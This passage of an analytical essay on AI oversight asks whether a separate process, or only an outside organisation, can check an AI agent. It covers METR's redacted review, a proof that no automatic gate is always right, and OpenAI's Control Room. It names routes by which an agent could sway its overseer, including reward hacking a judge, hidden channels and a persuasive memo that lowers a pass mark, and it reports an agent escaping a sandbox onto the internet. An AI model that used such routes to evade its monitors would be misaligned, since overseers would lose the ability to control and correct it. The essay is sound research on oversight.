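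The terms gave METR some protection. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than mistaking the report for a complete one.

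But readers still have to trust METR on the most important part. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. A third opinion would be valuable, but the redactions prevent one. They also prevent outsiders from repeating METR's analysis. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

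Anthropic's formal power over a review is a poor guide to how much it removes. It could have redacted anything in the October review or blocked its publication, but it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. In November, it could redact only non-public information, yet it redacted heavily. This is probably because the October review contained few secrets, since its only source was the risk report. METR's deeper access in November gave it a better basis for its conclusions, but the public could see a smaller share of that basis.

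METR also depended on Anthropic in less visible ways. Anthropic collected the data, invited METR in, and can choose other evaluators next time. It already works with two others, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR says on its website that AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also given it access and tokens, which it uses in its research. An evaluator needs access to do this work, so a company can put pressure on it even without paying it a fee.

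There is no sign that this pressure changed METR's conclusions, and its published criticism of two risk reports suggests that it did not. The Gujarat auditors had no comparable record of publicly criticising their clients. Still, METR's independence depends largely on its own character and reputation, whereas the Gujarat reform worked even on audit firms that were falsifying readings elsewhere in the same season. Nothing in the current arrangement would make a less scrupulous evaluator behave as well as METR. No neutral body assigns the evaluators, and no second team with the same access re-checks a sample of their findings.

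METR could not have stopped anything either, because it had no vote on whether Anthropic trained or released a model.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to see the full report. A congressional committee would not need an invitation from Anthropic, and Anthropic could not replace it with a more agreeable one. The committee could have other experts check METR's reading of the redacted evidence, but it would still be working from data that Anthropic had decided to collect.

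## When a separate process is enough

METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and had no power to stop anything there. The delivery company's sealed server can reject a new version every night, although the company owns it outright. People who think a separate process is enough can build an argument on that contrast:

1. Oversight fails when the optimiser can move the verdict without doing better work.
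2. The optimiser can do this by editing the overseer, supplying its evidence, changing its rules or sharing its state.
3. A separate process that passes the tests of editability, data and authorisation closes these routes.
4. So the overseer doesn't need to belong to a second organisation.

The opening claim is hard to deny, because a score that rises when the work gets worse is a weak check. But the claim describes only one way oversight can fail, and the conclusion follows only if there are no others. An overseer can also make an honest mistake, as when the hidden audit in the Atari experiment kept a worse policy. Or it can be right and have no effect, like an auditor who is only allowed to publish an opinion. A second organisation doesn't fix either problem by itself, so this gap in the argument gives little support to the view that a separate organisation is needed.

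The list of routes also leaves out learning what the overseer fails to detect. Volkswagen used none of the listed routes, because its cars recognised the test. The model that Wong and colleagues trained learned from penalties alone which hacks its judge would miss. Adding a route is clearer than counting these cases as "supplying its evidence", since every candidate supplies evidence in that sense by being tested. Being a separate organisation did not protect the American regulator from being fooled this way. Taking different measurements can help, and a company can do that with its own product.

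The three tests also don't close every route. A second copy of the agent's model can pass all three and still share the agent's mistakes, so the company has to check separately whether the overseer and the agent have a common origin. If they do, the company can fix that too without hiring anyone.

With these repairs, the argument works well against the coding agent. The problem is the authorisation test, which requires permission from a named party *other than the optimiser*. The safety engineer meets that condition as long as the agent is the only optimiser.

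### When the owner wants a pass

A company that owns both processes can edit both. If the launch is on Friday and no version has passed by Thursday, the company is also looking for a way to get one through, and lowering the pass mark is one of the easiest. This doesn't require bad faith, because people with a deadline find good reasons for the convenient option.

AI companies are in this position when they apply their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that the policy commits OpenAI to halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that some experts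 thought the company might already have reached it. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt such a policy, but the commitment to halt is voluntary.

As Sawaf points out about policies of this kind, the developer sets the thresholds, runs the evaluations and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also stands to lose if it finds that the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which shows that a developer can change the rules as well as interpret them.

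### External to which optimiser

Defenders of the process reading can reply that "external", like "taller", compares one thing with another. An overseer is external to an optimiser if the optimiser cannot edit it, supply its evidence or authorise changes to its rules, and the two share no state. By this definition, the sealed suite is external to the agent but not to the company. Much of the dispute between the two readings is about which optimiser the overseer should be external to.

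The same tests apply one level up, to the company and its auditor. The tests are whether the company can edit its auditor, by replacing the firm or cutting its fee, whether the auditor takes its own measurements, and who may change the standard it applies. The audit firms in Gujarat had their own directors but still failed the first test, because each plant chose and paid its auditor.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't let the company handle each level separately, because an overseer that is external to one optimiser may not be external to another. For example, the auditor with the monthly folder is independent of the company, but the agent writes part of what the auditor reads.

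The levels can also affect each other. Suppose the agent writes a memo arguing that a pass mark of 95 is unreasonably strict. The head of product, who badly wants a launch, finds it convincing and gets the mark lowered. The agent has now changed the pass mark through a person, and the earlier test for editability counts changes made through people. The agent didn't need access to the server, because the company already wanted what it suggested. An owner under pressure can therefore weaken the separation between the agent and the suite, even if nobody changes the permissions.

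### Where the regress can stop

If the company needs an overseer, the overseer presumably needs one too, because it has competing interests too. A regulator, for example, has to defend its budget and please a minister who would like credit for new jobs at an AI company. Adding another body to oversee each overseer would create an endless chain.

The returns from adding overseers fall quickly. Suppose bad releases would cost the delivery company £500,000 a year without oversight, and each overseer costs £50,000 a year and prevents nine tenths of the remaining losses. The first overseer saves £450,000. A second saves £45,000, which is less than it costs, so the company should stop at one. If the losses were a hundred times as large, the second would save £4.5 million and the third £450,000, but a fourth would save only £45,000, so the company should stop at three.

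The figures are invented, but they help explain why the IEC's rules require a more distant assessor as the possible harm increases. The figures hold only if each overseer's failures are independent of the others'. If the company, the regulator and the minister all want the same launch, the third overseer may add almost no protection.

It is better to stop with somebody who is harmed by a false pass. When the test passes a bad route, the delivery company has to refund its own customers, usually within days. Its executives may be tempted on a given day, but over a year they want an accurate test. The US Navy had a similar stake in its submarine software, which may be why one Navy laboratory could reasonably check another. If most of the harm would fall on strangers, the owner has much less reason to want accuracy, and a process that only the owner controls is not enough.

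The chain can also form a circle. Courts can overrule a government, a parliament can rewrite the law that the courts apply, and voters can replace the parliament, so nobody is at the top. $E$ allows this because each body can be external to the next, provided that they don't all come under the same pressure at once.

Regulators, one level above the owner, now have some power over AI companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the EU has been able to order a model's withdrawal from its market since August 2026. No company appoints or pays the officials who would give that order, and companies can challenge such decisions in court. These officials do better on editing and permission than any evaluator a company invites in, but worse on evidence if they have to rely on what the company reports.

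### Sawaf's case against judging oneself

Sawaf, writing in May 2026, would not accept that a company's own process can be enough at any level. He thinks a company that judges its own AI system is not governing it at all, even badly. Some activities, such as photography, still count when people do them to themselves. Refereeing and licensing do not, he argues, because the judgment counts only if its authority comes from someone other than the party being judged, so a football match officiated by one of the teams has no referee.

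That argument is about the word "governance" and has no bearing on whether the vans run on time. If the delivery company stopped calling its sealed server "governance", the server would still reject the same versions.

Sawaf's case is much harder to answer when he grants that a company's internal check catches every harmful output. People outside the company still can't tell it from a check that catches half of them, because all the evidence of its success comes from the company. Sawaf calls this the gap between capability and legitimacy, and compares the check to a brilliant audit by somebody on the firm's payroll. Improving the check doesn't close the gap, so if the public has to bear the risk, it has good reason to want somebody outside the company to look, however skilled the company's staff are.

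Sawaf also argues that self-judgment is unreliable. A system and an evaluator on the same computing "substrate" fail together, so if one drifts, the other may too. He exempts evaluators whose failures are independent of the system's, such as a thermostat measuring a room. That exception covers much of what the process reading requires, since a hidden test written in ordinary code does not drift when the agent does. Sawaf tends to treat running on the same machinery and belonging to the same company as one arrangement, though either can be true without the other. His point about correlated failure is an objection to using a second copy of the model as judge, while his point about legitimacy is an objection to the owner acting as judge.

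More broadly, he objects that all current arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation, including regulation, which relies largely on what developers report. He proposes judging a framework against a range of threats, from a chatbot misleading one user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems taking serious actions that no human approved. A framework passes only if it works against all of these threats, and in his view no existing framework does.

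He proposes replacing them with a judgment layer between the AI system and its users. It would examine each prompt before the system receives it and each response or action before it takes effect. Governments would write its rules, a body outside the developer's control would run it, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. He cites courts, financial auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators as precedents, but accepts that they all work far more slowly than this layer would have to.

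### Access, cost and the judge's own interests

Sawaf agrees that serious oversight has to reach the reasoning inside the system, and that only the developer can currently do this. But he argues that access doesn't have to come from inside the company, and leaves the technical design to a later paper. The layer he describes is at the system's edge, though. A model could plan something harmful in its reasoning and then send an innocent-looking message, and the layer would have to read the reasoning to detect this. It could also miss a model that is still in training or that only the company's researchers use, because neither has outside users. METR's assessment of Anthropic was about that kind of internal use.

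The precedents don't fully settle whether a separate process is enough. Drug companies usually run the trials of their own products, and the regulator judges the resulting data. These institutions have mostly separated the decision from the seller, but the evidence still comes largely from the seller.

Cost is another problem. OpenAI's new monitoring of its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That figure is for a system with full access and no second organisation to pay for. An outside layer would need its own computers and skilled staff, and the agent would have to wait for its answer before proceeding. If each check took half a second, a task of 1,000 steps would finish more than eight minutes later. That delay would hardly matter to the delivery company overnight,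 but it might matter to the operator of a power grid.

The hardest objection is about who runs the layer. A government that can read every prompt and block every answer will find uses for that power besides safety. It may also be lenient with a company it regards as a national asset. Letting outsiders inspect the layer's decisions would help with both problems. But Sawaf leaves open which bodies would operate it, where they would get their authority and how countries would coordinate. He thinks these questions become answerable once people accept that the judge must be outside. In Gujarat, the auditors were already outside and the result depended on who chose and paid them, which suggests that such questions should be settled first.

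His proposal also does not cover models that people run on their own machines, which he assigns to the law on software distribution. That may be sensible, but his own standard gives no credit for partial coverage, so the proposal should fail it.

### A proof that no automatic gate is always right

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies even to a perfectly separate gate. The paper models an AI agent as a computer program and the gate as another program, $V$, which examines the agent's current version $p$ and a candidate $q$. The gate must always finish and output 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". It is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement. The paper shows that no gate that must handle all possible programs can be both.

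The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program's true score $J$ is 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the current version print 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. Now consider a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

$$\text{output of } q = 1 - V(p,q).$$

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ prints 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ prints 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete.

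No gate, even one that tosses coins, can be right at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs. Asking for only one good candidate from a list doesn't help, because the program that generates the list can defeat the gate in the same way.

Hiding the gate's code on a sealed server makes the bad case less likely but can't restore the guarantee. Nobody can build this $q$ without the code, and Moser and colleagues call hiding it "a defense against a specific attacker". But the candidate that defeats the gate still exists, whether or not anyone can find it, and the agent learns a little more about how the gate decides from each verdict. Moving the server to an outside firm doesn't change this, because the proof doesn't depend on who owns $V$.

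This result concerns the worst case. A routing program that contains the company's test suite and plans bad routes only if it passes the suite would be unusual in practice. The theorem also rules out only having both guarantees at once. A gate that requires a machine-checked proof of improvement can be sound, but it will reject infinitely many real improvements that it has no proof for.

The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is no longer a program that is certain to finish. This gives some support to ending a chain of automatic gates with a person, but that person can still be wrong, and the safety engineer who has an hour to read forty proposals probably will be.

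### What a time limit restores

The guarantees return if the gate scores candidates only on what they do within a time limit. Suppose it gives each candidate at most $T$ steps, considers a fixed number of candidates, and limits the time for producing each one. It can then run them all and pick one that scores better within the limit. Moser and colleagues prove that, as measured by the time-limited score, this search never returns a false improvement and never misses an available one. The self-referential trick fails because $q$ would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search takes longer than $T$ steps, so $q$ runs out of time and scores 0.

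But the time-limited score can rise while the true score falls. A program might solve all ten routing problems in a test, but each just after the time limit, so its test score is 0. An update then makes it solve one problem within the limit but ruins its answer to another. The test score rises to 1, although the program now solves only nine problems. After four more updates like this, the test score is 5 and the program solves only five problems.

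| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

*A ten-problem version of the construction by Moser and colleagues.*

The gate's score is accurate in every round, and nobody has cheated or edited anything. Again, an optimiser has raised the verdict without using any of the four routes in the original argument. Whether the loss matters depends on the reason for the limit. If the drivers leave at six, a perfect route that arrives at seven is useless, and the limit reflects a real constraint. If the limit is only there to save computing time, the company is discarding good answers. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with a larger limit from time to time, which would reveal the loss.

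### No perfect boundary inside one world

The definition of process separation assumes that somebody can list everything the agent can affect. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why that is an idealisation. It describes Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only on the screen and affects only with the controller, so the buttons are a complete list of what he can do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same materials as everything else in it. She has no equivalent of the controller to provide a complete list of her actions.

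"Embedded Agency" argues that standard theories of rational agents describe Alexei, who plays a video game and can affect it only by pressing buttons, while real agents are like Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. Relying on "no write access" treats the coding agent like Alexei, because it means that none of the agent's buttons changes the test suite. But the agent and the suite both run on physical machines in the same world. The same engineers may look after both, and they read what the agent writes. A list of permissions covers only the channels that someone thought of, so the agent might still affect the suite through the machines or the engineers.

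In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment for running models, and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

Demski and Garrabrant note that a large environment may contain other copies of an agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's own actions end. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, each might reason as if its choice settled what both will do. A reviewer with the agent's weights is in a roughly similar position, though it gets different instructions and sees the finished code. When the agent concludes that unloading time is too small to matter, the reviewer may well reach the same conclusion without any message passing between them, so a firewall can't prevent it.

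Boundaries are still useful, because a hidden channel matters only if the agent finds it and it carries enough influence to change a verdict. At the delivery company, the agent is far more likely to sway the overseer with a persuasive memo than through an exotic hidden channel. A separate organisation has imperfect boundaries too, since its staff change jobs and may use the same cloud provider. But whether a boundary is closed depends on the agent's abilities, so the company should trace the routes again whenever it gives its agent a stronger model.

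### OpenAI's system for halting jobs

In November 2026, OpenAI announced an overseer that runs as a separate process on a very large scale. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and can stop research jobs in which a model produces output, such as training runs and evaluations.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they can raise an alarm or suspend the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

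The job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to avoid checking every request again. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it is working again. An agent that crashed Control Room would therefore stop itself rather than get its work approved by default.

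The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or monitor decides to stop the job, whereas the earlier agent's two and a half hours presumably included the time it took to notice the problem. The two times therefore aren't directly comparable. Stopping jobs faster doesn't help when the monitors miss a problem, and monitors from the same family as the models they watch may make some of the same mistakes.

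The system is well protected from editing by a model in training, and its evidence is reasonably independent of the model because the monitors see the model's actions as well as its account of them. The system offers no separation from OpenAI, a different optimiser, because the company writes the rules, operates the switch and decides when a job may resume.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would add a form of authorisation and leave a useful record of why a run went ahead. For a run to be explicitly authorised in a way that constrains the company, someone outside the company would also have to be able to refuse permission.

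### Five overseers

The table applies the tests to Control Room and four other arrangements. The last two columns name different optimisers.

| Overseer | Who can edit it | Where its evidence comes from | Who may change its rules | External to the AI system? | External to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test in one company | Company staff | It runs each version itself | Company staff | Yes, if no indirect route exists | No |
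| Second copy of the model as judge | Company staff | It reads the agent's work | Company staff | Partly, because the weights are the same | No |
| Internal safety team deciding on release | Executives, through jobs and budgets | Company tests and reports | Executives | Mostly, if the AI system doesn't write the reports | No |
| Auditor paid by the audited firm | The firm, by hiring another auditor | Its own measurements, or the firm's | The law, the contract or the auditor | Only if it takes its own measurements | Weakly |
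| OpenAI's Control Room | OpenAI staff | Monitors that read reasoning and actions | OpenAI | Largely | No |

*Five overseers and two optimisers.*

An internal safety team often has less power than the table's description suggests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, that reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

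Sawaf gives an example of what can happen next, from a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI planned to let users who had passed an age check generate adult content, and it went ahead after its safety staff warned against it. The leadership may have had good reasons, and one newspaper report is weak evidence about any company's habits. Still, a sealed server would not have made a difference, because the staff had already given their judgment and the people who disagreed had the authority to proceed.

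The paid auditor is the only one of the five with any separation from the company. It is also the easiest to improve, since an industry could copy Gujarat's rules on how auditors are paid and assigned, though the auditor would still need to measure something for itself. The simplest way to improve a hidden test is to let an outsider veto changes to the pass mark. The company could keep the server, the problems and the nightly schedule.
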